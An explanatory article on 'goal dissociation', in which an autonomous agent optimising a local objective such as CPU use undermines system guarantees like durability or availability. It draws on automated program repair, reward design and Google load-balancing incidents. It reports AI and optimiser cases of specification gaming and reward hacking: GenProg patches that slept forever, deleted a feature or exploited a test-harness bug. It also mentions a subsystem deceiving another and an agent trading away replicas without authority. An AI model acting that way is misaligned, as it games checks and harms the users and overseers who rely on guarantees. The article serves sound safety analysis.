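# Goal dissociation in autonomous agents: how a local objective such as minimising CPU use can undermine system guarantees

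## What goal dissociation means

Goal dissociation is a failure in which an autonomous agent achieves its own narrow objective in a way that works against the purpose of the larger system it serves. For example, a program told to reduce processor (CPU) use on a group of servers might shut down the backup copies of a database. This reduces CPU use but leaves the users' data less protected against the next disk failure. Engineers who run large computer services encounter this problem in automatic controllers, and AI safety researchers study it in trained models, mostly under other names.

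An early case involving CPU use comes from automated program repair, which tries to make software fix other software. Westley Weimer, ThanhVu Nguyen, Claire Le Goues and Stephanie Forrest introduced the research tool GenProg in 2009. GenProg takes a program with a known bug and a set of tests. It generates candidate patches by deleting, inserting and replacing statements, runs the tests on each candidate, and breeds the next generation from the candidates with the highest fitness, a score that rises with the number of tests passed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that in one project the fitness function also limited a program's CPU use, to prevent runaway computation. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever, which kept them under the limit because a sleeping program computes nothing, but also meant they never finished.

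The project capped CPU use, but nobody had asked GenProg to minimise it, a point that is sometimes easy to misremember. The two accounts of the case differ slightly. Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, lists the sleeping programs as a lesson about sandboxing (isolating untrusted code while it runs) and refers to CPU-usage tests for infinite loops, whereas Lehman and colleagues refer to the fitness function. Weimer co-wrote both accounts, so the difference may be only in wording. Neither account gives figures for how many programs slept or how they scored.

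In their retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), GenProg's creators judge that many of its design decisions mattered less than its role as an existence proof. The field has since moved on to many other methods.

### Terms

"Goal dissociation" has no agreed definition in AI safety or distributed systems engineering, so its meaning may differ between sources. The nearest settled concept is the "displacement of goals", which the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1940. He observed that bureaucracies come to treat rules, which began as means, as ends in themselves. Merton's officials lost sight of a wider purpose they had once known, whereas a software agent may never have had that purpose.

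An *agent* is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes an autonomous system as a collection of agents that pursue their own goals while coordinating to achieve the goals of the whole system. Dissociation is possible because the agents' goals are separate from the system's. A *local objective* is the quantity that one agent is meant to improve, such as CPU use on its own machines. A *system guarantee* is a property that the whole system should maintain, such as staying available, preserving stored data or answering in time. Engineers often write such a guarantee as a *service-level objective*, a numerical target such as answering 99.9% of requests within 200 milliseconds. To meet these targets, they run several *replicas*, copies of a service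 or its data that let the system survive the loss of some.

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people really want. CPU use is a proxy for waste or cost. The tests that drive GenProg are also a proxy. Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer say in *Current Challenges in Automatic Software Repair* that test suites serve in place of complete specifications, which few programs have.

An *optimiser* is any process that searches for actions or designs that score better on an objective. This broad definition covers a *controller*, which repeatedly measures a quantity and adjusts a setting to bring that quantity to a target; an *autoscaler*, which adds or removes computing resources according to measured demand; and a trained model. Some AI researchers reserve the word for systems that search internally against an explicitly represented objective, which would exclude a thermostat. In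 the 2013 story the optimiser was GenProg, and the sleeping programs it produced had no aims of their own.

### Goals that end and goals that continue

Sifakis divides an agent's goals into two kinds. A transient goal ends when the agent reaches it, such as parking the car or charging the battery to 80%. An invariant goal is a condition that must hold the whole time, such as never colliding with anything. In a storage service, the typical invariant is that the service never loses an acknowledged write, which is data it has told a client it has saved.

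"Minimise CPU use" fits neither description. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) puts preferences to optimise in a separate category and points out that a preference does not specify when the agent has satisfied it. It only ranks the alternatives. Sifakis gives keeping resource use within reasonable limits as an example of an invariant. An agent with that goal has no reason to reduce CPU use further once it is inside the limit, whereas an agent with a preference for lower use always does. Once the obvious waste is gone, the remaining ways to lower CPU use affect useful work, and the preference still ranks them above doing nothing.

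Sifakis also notes that invariants rule out bad outcomes but don't ensure progress. A program that sleeps forever stays within a CPU cap. Le Goues and her co-authors give a similar example of a web server that crashes on a certain malicious request. If the only test is that the server must not crash, a patch can replace the request-handling function with a line that returns nothing. The patched server survives the attack but serves no requests. A guarantee such as availability therefore has to include what must happen as well as what must not.

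Engineers can put a guarantee into an agent's objective in two ways. A *constraint* forbids any action that breaks the guarantee. A *penalty* subtracts from the score when an action breaks the guarantee, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty.

### A working test

Since the term has no standard definition, it needs a test that can tell one case from another. An action is an instance of goal dissociation if:

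1. the action improves the agent's local objective;
2. the action breaks or weakens a system guarantee; and
3. the agent would not have chosen the action had the guarantee counted in its choice.

For the CPU agent, *c(a)* is the CPU use that follows from action *a*, *a₀* is leaving things as they are, and *a\** is the action the agent chooses. The first part requires *c(a\*)* < *c(a₀)*. The second requires that the guarantee is weaker under *a\** than under *a₀*. The third requires that the agent would have chosen a different action if it had minimised *c* only over the actions that preserve the guarantee.

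Suppose a service keeps three replicas of each record and acknowledges a write once two of them hold it. The agent stops two replicas and changes the setting so that one copy is enough. CPU use falls, which meets the first part. Durability is weaker even before a disk fails. This meets the second part, which includes "weakens" as well as "breaks" to cover such cases. The third part is met because the agent would have left the replicas running and looked for savings elsewhere if its objective had included durability.

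The third part separates different causes of damage to a guarantee, although it may look redundant because a strict constraint would exclude any action that breaks the guarantee. An agent may have considered the guarantee but given more weight to something else, or considered it and chosen an action that went wrong anyway. A narrow objective is not the reason for the damage in either case.

The counterfactual is usually hard to check after the event, but GenProg offers one case with direct evidence. Weimer reports an early trial on a web server called nullhttpd, with five tests and one bug, a security hole in the handling of POST requests (the kind a browser uses to submit a form). GenProg's repair removed POST handling altogether. The patch passed the tests, but the server lost a function that its users needed. When the researchers added a sixth test, which put the missing requirement into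 the score, GenProg produced a high-quality repair. This change is what the third part predicts.

The sleeping programs fit the definition less well because the first part is doubtful. Sleeping kept a program within the cap, but neither account reports that it raised the number of tests passed. The second part holds because a program that never returns is useless, and the third holds because a limit on elapsed time would probably have caught these programs. The case is better evidence that a resource measure can miss a stalled program than that minimising CPU use causes harm.

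### Four failures that look similar

Suppose the CPU agent tries to stop an unused test database, but an ordinary bug in its script stops the live one instead. CPU use falls and the guarantee breaks, but the third part fails because the agent would still run the faulty script if durability were added to its objective. Other bugs fail at the first part. For example, Weimer lists GenProg variants that earned no score but allocated memory in an endless loop until Linux ran short and sometimes killed GenProg itself.

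Bugs and objectives can also combine to cause a failure. In some trials, GenProg's test harness and the one for the programming language PHP decoded a program's exit status differently, so a program that always crashed could be recorded as passing. GenProg responded with a patch that made the program crash every time. The decoding error was an ordinary bug that would have spoiled a few results on its own, but a search for high scores was bound to favour any patch that exploited it. The bug and the objective both contributed to the failure, and if only the decoder were repaired, the search could still exploit the next error of the same kind.

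**A trade-off that somebody accepted.** An operator may decide to run a cache with a single replica overnight, because the service can rebuild the cache from the main database in a few minutes. This reduces CPU use but weakens availability. The operator gave weight to the guarantee but judged the saving to be worth more. An agent can accept such a trade-off only if somebody with authority over the guarantee has left that decision to it, so a log entry in which the agent calls the risk acceptable is not enough by itself.

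**Goal drift** is a change in an agent's goal over time. An agent may start with the instruction to cut CPU use without touching production data and, several hundred steps later, try only to cut CPU use. Researchers have tested language-model agents for this. Drift can lead to dissociation because the goal no longer includes the guarantee when the agent acts. But an agent whose objective was too narrow from the start can do the same damage without any drift, and reminding it of its original instructions would not help.

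**Goal misgeneralisation.** A model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it in new conditions. For example, a model might be trained to save power in a data centre where every quiet machine is spare. The goal it learns may be "shut down quiet machines". In a new data centre where some quiet machines are standby replicas, it would shut those down too. The designers may well have included durability in the training reward, but this made no difference because shutting down a quiet machine never reduced durability in training. In that case, all three parts of the test hold for the goal the model learned, but the third fails for the objective the designers wrote, because that objective included the guarantee. Misgeneralisation is therefore one route to dissociation, but it requires a change of conditions, unlike the replica example in the previous section.

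### Specification gaming and Goodhart's law

Goal dissociation shares much with two established ideas, Goodhart's law and specification gaming. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Later writers extended this to any measure used as a target and divided it into four variants. *Specification gaming* means satisfying the literal objective in a way its author did not intend. The term was popularised largely by a public list of examples that Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, began in 2018. When the objective is a training reward, specification gaming is usually called *reward hacking*.

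Lehman and colleagues connect goal dissociation with specification gaming when they compare digital evolution to someone who keeps the letter of the law and ignores its spirit. Their collection also shows that specification gaming can occur without a wider system or a service guarantee to undermine. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk, and scored them on average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over instead of walking.

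Goal dissociation does not require a loophole. An agent that switches off replicas to save CPU may be doing exactly what its author intended. The author did not know, or did not write down, that another team relied on those replicas. The measure can also remain accurate, since CPU use did fall and the dashboard reports it correctly. Goodhart's law concerns how well a measure still works as a guide to something else, whereas goal dissociation concerns the damage to the system. The two often occur together, but someone who looks only for a corrupted metric will miss cases in which the metric is accurate but the system no longer meets its guarantee.

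### How an agent comes to have a local objective

The simplest way for an agent to get an objective is for a person to assign it by writing an instruction, a configuration file or a fitness function. The advantage is that people can read the objective and ask before deployment which guarantees it leaves out.

Training is harder to inspect. Developers reward a model for certain results, and the model acquires tendencies that earned reward in the situations it encountered. The resulting objective isn't written down, so people have to infer it from behaviour. As the standby replicas show, behaviour in familiar conditions may not reveal it.

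An agent can also adopt a local objective as a step towards a larger task. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use the term *subsystem alignment* for the problem of preventing an agent's parts from working against each other. They imagine an agent with one subsystem that tries to form accurate beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track how well the agent is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, deceiving the first may be an easier way for it to register success than actually succeeding. They concede that it is not very realistic to treat the two as separate agents with their own goals, but they argue that conflict between parts is hard to avoid, especially when nobody built those parts on purpose.

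In the CPU case, someone asks an agent to make a service cheaper without harming its users. The agent reasons that processors are the largest cost, sets itself the subgoal of lowering CPU use, and hands that subgoal to a second agent. The second agent receives only the subgoal, which doesn't mention users. AI safety researchers use the term *intrinsification* for the further step in which a system comes to hold such an instrumental goal permanently and for its own sake. The second agent can harm users even without that step, because the first agent left the guarantee out of the handover.

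## How a requirement left out of the objective gets traded away

A service spends processor time on many things besides answering requests. Much of this work protects a guarantee, and people may not notice it is missing until something goes wrong.

| Work that uses CPU | What it does | Guarantee it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Spare replicas | Take over when another copy fails | Availability |
| Health checks | Test every few seconds whether each copy still responds | Availability, since traffic can move away from a dead copy |
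| Replication | Sends each write to other machines | Durability |
| Backups | Keep older versions of the data | Recovery from a mistaken deletion, which replication would copy everywhere |
| Logging | Records what happened and who did it | Audit, and diagnosis after a fault |
| Encryption | Makes data unreadable without a key | Confidentiality |

An agent that minimises CPU use treats every row of this table as waste. Its objective counts only total CPU use, so a cycle spent compressing a backup counts the same as a cycle spent in a forgotten loop. The objective has no term for the mistaken deletion that the backup would have undone. Answering requests also uses CPU, so switching the service off would best meet the bare objective. Users would notice that within minutes, and somebody would stop the agent. A missing backup can go unnoticed for months, so backups are more exposed than request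 handling.

### A model with missing attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of trade mathematically. A person relies on a robot to change the world for her, and her utility *U* rises with each of *L* attributes of the world. The robot receives a proxy utility that rises with only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*. The possible states of the world *s* are those that satisfy a resource limit, *C(s)* ≤ 0. *C* also rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of a shared allowance. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The model assumes only that the robot's search moves through possible states and eventually brings the proxy as high as the limit permits.

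In the CPU case, the attributes might be idle processor capacity, availability, durability, response speed and confidentiality. The proxy includes only idle capacity, but all five attributes must share the cluster's total capacity.

By the first theorem, if a robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state. Suppose durability were still above its minimum. The robot could give up a little durability and use the freed resources for idle capacity. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final. The proof requires only that durability uses some of the allowance and adds nothing to the proxy.

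An attribute at its minimum may still be tolerable, and the main theorem gives the condition under which it is not. The condition is that, for every utility level *u*, the set of possible states worth at least *u* is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. Maximising any proxy that leaves out an attribute then eventually brings utility down to a given level *u* or below, as long as the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, without compactness, there is some incomplete proxy that a robot can maximise while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

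Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of attribute *i* as (∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*)/(∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*), the utility gained per unit of allowance spent on it. The condition holds if:

1. each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute grows, and tends to zero;
2. utility and resource cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute; and
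3. the cost of adding more of an attribute never falls below some fixed positive amount.

A cluster probably fits the first of these, since the fiftieth idle core is worth far less than the last copy of the data. It fits the second less well because guarantees interact.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can go below zero, the best allocation is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. The designers leave out well-being because it is extremely hard to measure, whereas revenue is easy. Cluster operators are in a similar position, because they can read CPU use every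 few seconds but may learn about durability only when a disk fails.

The theorem's conclusion that utility can fall without limit does not apply to a real service, because availability cannot drop below zero. The first theorem's conclusion still applies, and in a storage service, minimum durability means that no copy of the data survives.

Another limitation is that the model covers only proxies that ignore an attribute entirely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports this criticism from a 2026 review by Neth, who pointed out that a proxy can respond to every attribute and still be too simple. The paper gives a condition under which such a proxy can also be catastrophic. It also shows that an error about a single outcome can be enough, using a model of an agent that controls two railway switches. One of the four possible settings makes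 two trains collide. The agent's values match the human ones for the other three settings, but it ranks the collision highest. A check that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the settings would pass this agent. The result shows that a harmful proxy could pass the check, but not that training would be likely to produce one.

### When savings are harmless

A saving does no harm while the system has slack, meaning capacity that supports nothing anyone values. A crashed job that still uses a processor is slack, and so are the extra replicas when a service runs ten but needs three. In the model, slack corresponds to *C(s)* < 0. Once *C(s)* reaches zero, any further saving must take capacity from something the person values.

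Measurements in *Learning to Remember* (Shaikh, Reali and Femminella, 2026) show roughly where slack ends. The researchers tested several autoscalers on Kubernetes, which runs services in containers, with average response time limited to 50 milliseconds. On one sequence of demand, KEDA, an industry-standard tool that adds replicas according to the rate of requests, kept 47.2 replicas on average and responded in 21.1 milliseconds. The researchers' own trained agent kept 24.5 replicas and responded in 21.2 milliseconds, so nearly half of KEDA's replicas were slack in terms of average response time. When the researchers restricted the same agent to the latest reading instead of the last eight, it kept 7.4 replicas and the response time rose to 28.4 milliseconds, still within the limit but with less margin. These are single runs, and they measure replicas rather than CPU use.

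An agent has no reason to use up the slack first. Stopping replication may take one command, whereas finding a forgotten job takes investigation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the worst case, in which the robot gives up a large amount of an attribute left out of its objective for a tiny gain in one that is included. Against such a robot, the person can do no better than switch it off immediately.

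### Their remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simplest remedy is to hold every attribute the proxy omits at its current value. With a suitable proxy, any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility, because nothing else changes. An operator could apply this to the CPU agent by freezing the replica counts, backup schedules and encryption settings and letting the agent adjust the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is difficult in general, because the robot would have to avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed.

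They also consider a person who regularly reviews the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or turns it off. This helps if the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it changes each attribute no more than its gain in the proxy requires. At each review, the person names the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivity, the ones she currently cares about most. Small improvements in the proxy then also raise her utility. The guarantee only holds near the current state, so the robot must make only small changes between reviews. A weekly review would offer little protection against an agent that can reconfigure forty services in an hour.

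The two remedies can be combined, so that the robot keeps unnamed attributes fixed and the person names the most and least sensitive attributes at each review. The process then converges to the best possible state, given further assumptions about the shapes of *U* and *C*. The authors acknowledge that both remedies are hard to implement.

### An illustration with three replicas

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Each replica of a service uses 2 cores and is down with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The service runs three replicas and needs a majority of them, so it is unavailable when at least two are down:

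3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

This design is therefore available 99.9702% of the time. The table compares it with a single copy and with five replicas that also need a majority.

| Design | Cores | Unavailability | Expected downtime per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 2 | 1% | 87.6 hours |
| Three replicas | 6 | 0.0298% | 2.6 hours |
| Five replicas | 10 | 0.00099% | about 5 minutes |

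An agent that minimises CPU use chooses the single copy. This choice cuts CPU use by two thirds but makes expected downtime about 34 times as long.

An agent that removes replicas one at a time can do even worse. Suppose it stops one of the three replicas but keeps the rule that two must respond. Both remaining replicas then have to work, so the service is unavailable 1.99% of the time, or 174 hours a year. That is about twice the downtime of the single replica, and it uses twice the CPU.

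Assuming that replicas fail independently favours the larger designs, because real replicas often share a power supply or a software bug. If all three always failed together, the extra two would add nothing to availability, and removing them would save resources without harm.

### Adding a penalty for downtime

A natural fix is to add a penalty for downtime to the objective. The agent would then minimise the number of cores plus *λ* times the unavailability, where *λ* is the size of the penalty. One copy scores 2 + 0.01*λ* and three replicas score 6 + 0.000298*λ*. The agent would choose three replicas only if *λ* is greater than 4/0.009702, or about 412 cores per unit of unavailability.

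This threshold is easier to judge in dollars. It equates an hour of downtime with 412 core-hours, or about $21 if a core-hour costs 5 cents. An hour's outage would cost most businesses far more by their own estimate, so a penalty can work if someone chooses it with the right units in mind.

However, the right penalty depends on the other numbers. If a new version of the service needs 20 cores per replica, the threshold rises to about 4,120. With a penalty of 1,000, which was previously ample, the agent would then choose the single copy, even though nobody had changed their mind about downtime. A penalty can also be too large. With the original 2-core replicas, any *λ* above about 13,900 makes the agent spend CPU on five replicas.

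A constraint avoids this problem by stating the requirement directly. If the service may be unavailable at most 0.05% of the time, the single copy fails the requirement, and three replicas are the cheapest design that meets it, whatever a core costs.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same argument about training neural networks. They argue that a penalty coefficient sets a rate of exchange between two quantities but not the level either one reaches. Finding a coefficient that produces the right level often takes repeated attempts. In one example, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and the search for a suitable coefficient took seven full training runs. They also object to penalties on grounds of accountability, because relaxing a constraint visibly changes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient can pass for routine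 tuning.

Some designs are never selected by a penalty, whatever its coefficient. Suppose the engineers add an option to the replica example: one main copy with a slow standby, which uses 4 cores and is unavailable 0.6% of the time. A constraint that limits unavailability to 0.7% selects this design. A penalty never does, because the standby design beats the single copy only when *λ* is above 500 and beats three replicas only when *λ* is below 351. Ramirez and colleagues prove a similar result for a continuous problem in which every coefficient leads to one of two extremes.

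Pramono, Ren and Peng (2026), in *VERA*, encountered a related problem when they designed an agent to trim the memory limits of computing jobs. A job crashes if its limit falls below the memory it is using. The agent receives up to 1 point every two seconds for keeping the limit close to actual use, and loses between 2 and 4 points for a crash. They reasoned that an agent could gain by trimming until the job crashed, recovering, and then collecting efficiency points for the rest of the run. Four steps at the full rate, or eight seconds, would offset even the largest penalty. They therefore ended the training episode whenever a job crashed during its active phase, so the agent could earn nothing afterwards. This is a much stronger deterrent than the penalty alone, although it weakens towards the end of a job, when few points are left to lose.

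Constraints also have weaknesses. If the failure probability in the replica example rose from 1% to 1.3%, three replicas would miss the 0.05% limit by less than two minutes a year, and the agent would have to run five. The extra two would cut expected downtime by about four hours a year, but the constraint would require them even if that wasn't worth four more cores. Operators can soften this effect by applying the limit over a whole period. *BACC* (2026) describes an autoscaler that treats the permitted violations as a budget for the period, and reports that it meets its target with fewer replicas than fixed over-provisioning. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences that are negotiable, and that a constraint satisfied in training may not hold on new data. Enforcing a constraint in a running system is a separate engineering problem.

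### Would a competent engineer leave so much out?

An obvious objection is that no competent engineer would tell an agent to minimise CPU use and nothing else, and recent research on autoscaling largely supports this. *SLO-Scaler* (2026) criticises CPU-centred metrics for missing the response times that users experience, and its autoscaler forecasts the probability of violating the service-level objective. *K8S Power Irrigation* (2026) describes an agent that saves power by lowering processor frequencies. The agent's reward is highest at the lowest-power setting that still meets the performance requirement, and drops sharply at any lower setting.

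The agent that Shaikh and colleagues trained has a reward with four terms:

*R* = 0.55 *R*(latency) + 0.25 *R*(CPU) + 0.12 *R*(success) + 0.08 *R*(stability)

The latency term gives full marks up to 20 milliseconds, falls to half marks at 50 milliseconds and becomes negative beyond that. The success term gives full marks if at least 99% of requests succeed, and the stability term discourages frequent changes in the number of replicas. The CPU term gives full marks for staying within ten percentage points of a utilisation target, which the agent chooses from 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, so even this term does not reward low use.

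To check whether their results depended on these weights, the researchers changed each one by 50% in either direction and also varied all four together in 81 combinations. The ranking of the autoscalers stayed the same every time. However, they rescored finished runs without retraining the agents, so the check shows that the comparison is robust, but not how an agent would behave if trained with half the weight on latency.

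Pramono and colleagues trained separate agents with different penalties for trimming memory while a job is still starting up. With the smallest penalty, the agent reclaimed 31.6% of the spare memory and would have caused one crash in 100 runs. With a penalty five times as large, it reclaimed 9.6% and would have caused none. The crashes are hypothetical because the researchers logged the limits the agents chose without applying them.

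An agent can miss a requirement even when its reward includes it. Shaikh and colleagues also trained a simpler agent with the same reward. It kept only 1.26 replicas on average and met the 50-millisecond limit in 49.6% of steps, compared with 98.8% for the full version. The simpler agent had failed to learn a good policy, so this was not goal dissociation, although it looks as if the agent sacrificed response time to save resources. The reward gave latency the largest weight, and the simpler agent scored only 0.317, against 0.732 for the full one.

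An objective can also include a requirement but give it surprisingly little weight. *NL-CPS* (2026) describes an agent that places the management components of a Kubernetes cluster. Its reward subtracts 0.5 points for each millisecond of delay in the management interface, and 100 points multiplied by the share of deployments that fail. The stated aim is to prioritise a working cluster well above small gains in performance. Yet if one deployment in ten fails, the agent loses 10 points, the same as for 20 milliseconds of delay. Whether that weighting is right depends on the cluster, but the trade-off is hard to notice without doing the arithmetic.

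These rewards also leave out some requirements. Shaikh and colleagues' reward has no term for memory because, they explain, their test program depends mainly on the processor and never came close to running out of memory. This is reasonable for their experiment, but the omission would matter for a service that needs a lot of memory. Their reward also has no term for durability, backups or encryption. That matters less, because the agent can only set a CPU target and a multiplier on incoming traffic, so it can't stop a backup. In effect, the narrow set of actions holds those attributes fixed, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy.

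An agent with a command line has no such protection, and its objective may be a single sentence. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a prompt as an incomplete version of what the user wants, missing requirements the user never stated and alternatives the user rejected without recording why. A competent engineer might well ask a colleague to "get CPU use down on these machines" and expect the backups to survive, because the colleague knows the requirements that the request leaves out. The objection is therefore weaker for agents that take instructions in ordinary language than for autoscalers with carefully designed rewards.

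Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that translating a developer's intent completely into a formal objective is practically impossible. Their argument concerns general-purpose AI. A single storage service has far fewer requirements, but even a narrow objective can take several attempts to get right. Pramono and colleagues found in their experiments that the crash penalty did not always stop the agent from taking memory from a job that was already short of it, so they added another penalty for that case. Their final reward has six components, all about memory.

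## How a low usage reading can hide a failing system

Putting a guarantee into an agent's objective helps only if somebody measures whether the guarantee still holds. CPU use measures how much processor time a program consumed over an interval, not whether the guarantee holds. The figure can be the same whether the program spent that time answering users or returning errors.

For a service that answers requests, average CPU use is roughly the number of requests per second multiplied by the processor time each takes. A service that receives 1,000 requests a second and spends 2 milliseconds of processor time on each uses 2 cores. Suppose the reading falls to 0.2 cores. The table gives four possible explanations, with invented numbers.

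| What happened | Requests per second | CPU time per request | Actual CPU use | Successful answers per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers made the code ten times faster | 1,000 | 0.2 ms | 0.2 cores | 1,000 |
| A network fault blocks most requests | 100 | 2 ms | 0.2 cores | 100 |
| The service rejects every request with an error | 1,000 | 0.2 ms | 0.2 cores | 0 |
| The sensor is broken | 1,000 | 2 ms | 2 cores | 1,000 |

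A low CPU reading can mean that the code has become faster, the service is rejecting every request, a network fault is keeping requests from arriving, or the sensor is broken. An agent that minimises the reading scores equally well in all four cases. Counting successful answers exposes the service that rejects everything, but it doesn't distinguish faster code from a broken sensor, because users get the same answers in both cases. Telling those two apart takes a second measurement of the machine, such as its power draw. The network fault can also look like low demand unless somebody measures demand from the users' side.

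Waiting also lowers the reading. Many requests spend much of their time waiting for another server to respond, and according to *Load Balancing in the Datacenter*, a chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, this waiting often uses no CPU. If a service's database stalls, requests pile up and users see timeouts while CPU use falls. GenProg's sleeping programs stayed under their CPU cap for much the same reason.

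### The Google outage of 14 December 2020

A false reading of zero storage usage led to a global Google outage in December 2020. The User ID Service failed. It keeps a unique identifier for every Google account and handles the credentials that show a user has logged in. It stores account data in a database spread over many machines, which use a protocol called Paxos to agree on each update. One machine, the leader, writes the updates. For security, the service rejects requests when it detects that its data are out of date.

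SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* reproduces the main passages of Google's incident report. In October, Google was moving the User ID Service to a new system for managing quotas, the limits on how much of a resource each service may use. Engineers registered the service with the new system but left parts of the old one in place, and those parts reported the service's usage as 0. A grace period delayed the enforcement of quotas until 14 December, as IT World Canada explains, and the automation then reduced the quota to match the reported usage.

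The reduced quota, which SiliconANGLE (2020) identifies as a storage quota, applied to the account database. The Paxos leader could no longer write. Soon most reads returned outdated data. The service rejected this data, as designed, so Google could not verify who its users were. Gmail, Calendar, YouTube and Meet failed, and almost all traffic that required a login returned errors.

Google's timeline of the outage appears in GitLab's *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020), an incident record from a software-hosting company that runs on Google's cloud. The quota fell at 11:43 UTC. By 12:08 Google's engineers had found the cause and a possible fix. They switched off quota enforcement in one data centre at 12:22 and in all of them at 12:27, and error rates were back to normal at 12:33. The outage lasted 47 minutes according to most accounts, but 50 according to Google's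 preliminary statement, preserved in IsDown's *Google Cloud Infrastructure Components Incident #20013* (2020).

Google already had safety checks to block unintended quota changes, but they did not cover the case where one service reported zero load. In hindsight, the zero reading was implausible because the service stored a record for every account.

The cause was a bug in ordinary automation, with no learning agent involved. The case does not meet the third part of the working test for goal dissociation, because a quota system that gave full weight to availability would still have cut the quota of a service that appeared to store nothing. A constraint based on the same reading would also have failed, since the rule "never set a quota below current usage" allows any quota when usage reads 0.

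The grace period also delayed the mistake's effect by six to eleven weeks, depending on when in October the change took place. Such a delay helps people correct an error only if they have some sign of it, and here the service kept working normally until the day the automation acted.

### Servers that fail quickly

The failure in the third row of the table, where a service rejects every request, becomes more dangerous when other software treats low load as a sign of spare capacity. A *load balancer* decides which server receives each request. Google once used a policy called least-loaded round robin, in which each client counts its in-progress requests to each server and sends the next request to a server with the lowest count. Busy servers respond slowly, so their counts rise and clients send new requests to other servers.

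A badly broken server can return an error much faster than a healthy server can return an answer. Its count of unfinished requests stays low, so clients keep sending it more. Google calls this *sinkholing* and says its engineers learned about it from bad experience.

In a simplified example, one balancer spreads 5,000 requests a second evenly over ten servers, and each request takes 100 milliseconds. One server then breaks and starts returning errors in 1 millisecond. The policy keeps the number of requests in progress about equal on every server, so the broken server, which finishes each request 100 times faster, receives about 100 times as much traffic as each healthy one. That is 100/109 of the total, so about 92% of requests fail. CPU use probably falls across the whole group, because each healthy server now handles about 46 requests a second instead of 500.

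Google fixed this by counting recent errors as active requests, so that a failing server looks busy and traffic moves away from it. Before the fix, the balancer met its local objective by sending requests to the server with the fewest active ones, and users got errors as a result. Once errors were counted, it sent requests elsewhere, which meets the third part of the test. Sinkholing is therefore a clearer case of goal dissociation than the 2020 outage.

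A load balancer that relies on CPU use can send more traffic to a failing server. *Load is not what you should balance* (Wydrowski, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) points out that a server returning quick errors to some of its requests uses little CPU for the traffic it receives, and can attract more traffic as a result.

### Why YouTube stopped balancing by CPU

Wydrowski and colleagues describe Prequal, a load balancer that Google uses for most of YouTube and for many other large services. It replaced *weighted round robin*, which gives server *i* a share of the traffic proportional to

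*wᵢ* = *qᵢ*/*uᵢ*

where *qᵢ* is the server's recent rate of requests and *uᵢ* is its CPU use as a share of its allocation. A server that handles many requests with little CPU gets more of them, which evens out CPU use across the group. This was itself an improvement. Under least-loaded round robin, according to Google, the busiest server in a large service could use twice as much CPU as the least busy one, and weighted round robin reduced that gap greatly.

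Yet YouTube kept missing its service-level objectives, and the engineers traced this to uneven load that their usual readings did not show. On one-minute averages, every server for the YouTube homepage stayed within its CPU allocation. One-second readings showed frequent bursts at busy times, some to about twice the allocation. For example, a server that runs at 200% of its allocation for ten seconds and at 70% for the next fifty averages 92% over the minute, which looks safe.

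A burst above the allocation does little harm if the rest of the machine is idle, because the server can borrow the spare capacity. But Google's machines run many unrelated programs, and balancing a service's CPU use equally across its servers ignores the load from those programs. In one hypothetical example, a service has 100 servers, each with a guaranteed 40% of its machine, and other programs are using the remaining 60% on two of the machines. When demand rises to 110% of the service's total allocation, a balancer that equalises CPU use sends each server enough work to fill 44% of its machine. Ninety-eight servers can handle the extra work, but the system may throttle the other two to protect the other programs on those machines, which could slow down 2% of all requests.

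Prequal instead uses the number of requests in progress on each server and the server's recent response time. Clients regularly send small probes to randomly chosen servers and keep up to 16 replies. A server counts as "hot" if it has more requests in progress than most others, with the cut-off usually between the 60th and 90th percentiles. The client picks the fastest server that is not hot, or the one with the fewest requests in progress if all are hot. The request count is exact at the moment of the probe, whereas a CPU reading is always somewhat out of date because it is averaged over time. CPU readings also miss delays caused by programs competing for memory bandwidth or locks, which let only one program at a time use a shared resource.

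The team compared the two methods by switching live homepage traffic from one to the other. Response times for the slowest requests fell by 40–50%. The peak number of requests in progress fell from about 225 to about 50, and the highest one-second CPU readings roughly halved. Occasional error spikes, in which 0.01–0.1% of requests failed, almost disappeared. The improvement in median response time is less certain, since the paper gives 10–20% in one place and 5–10% in another.

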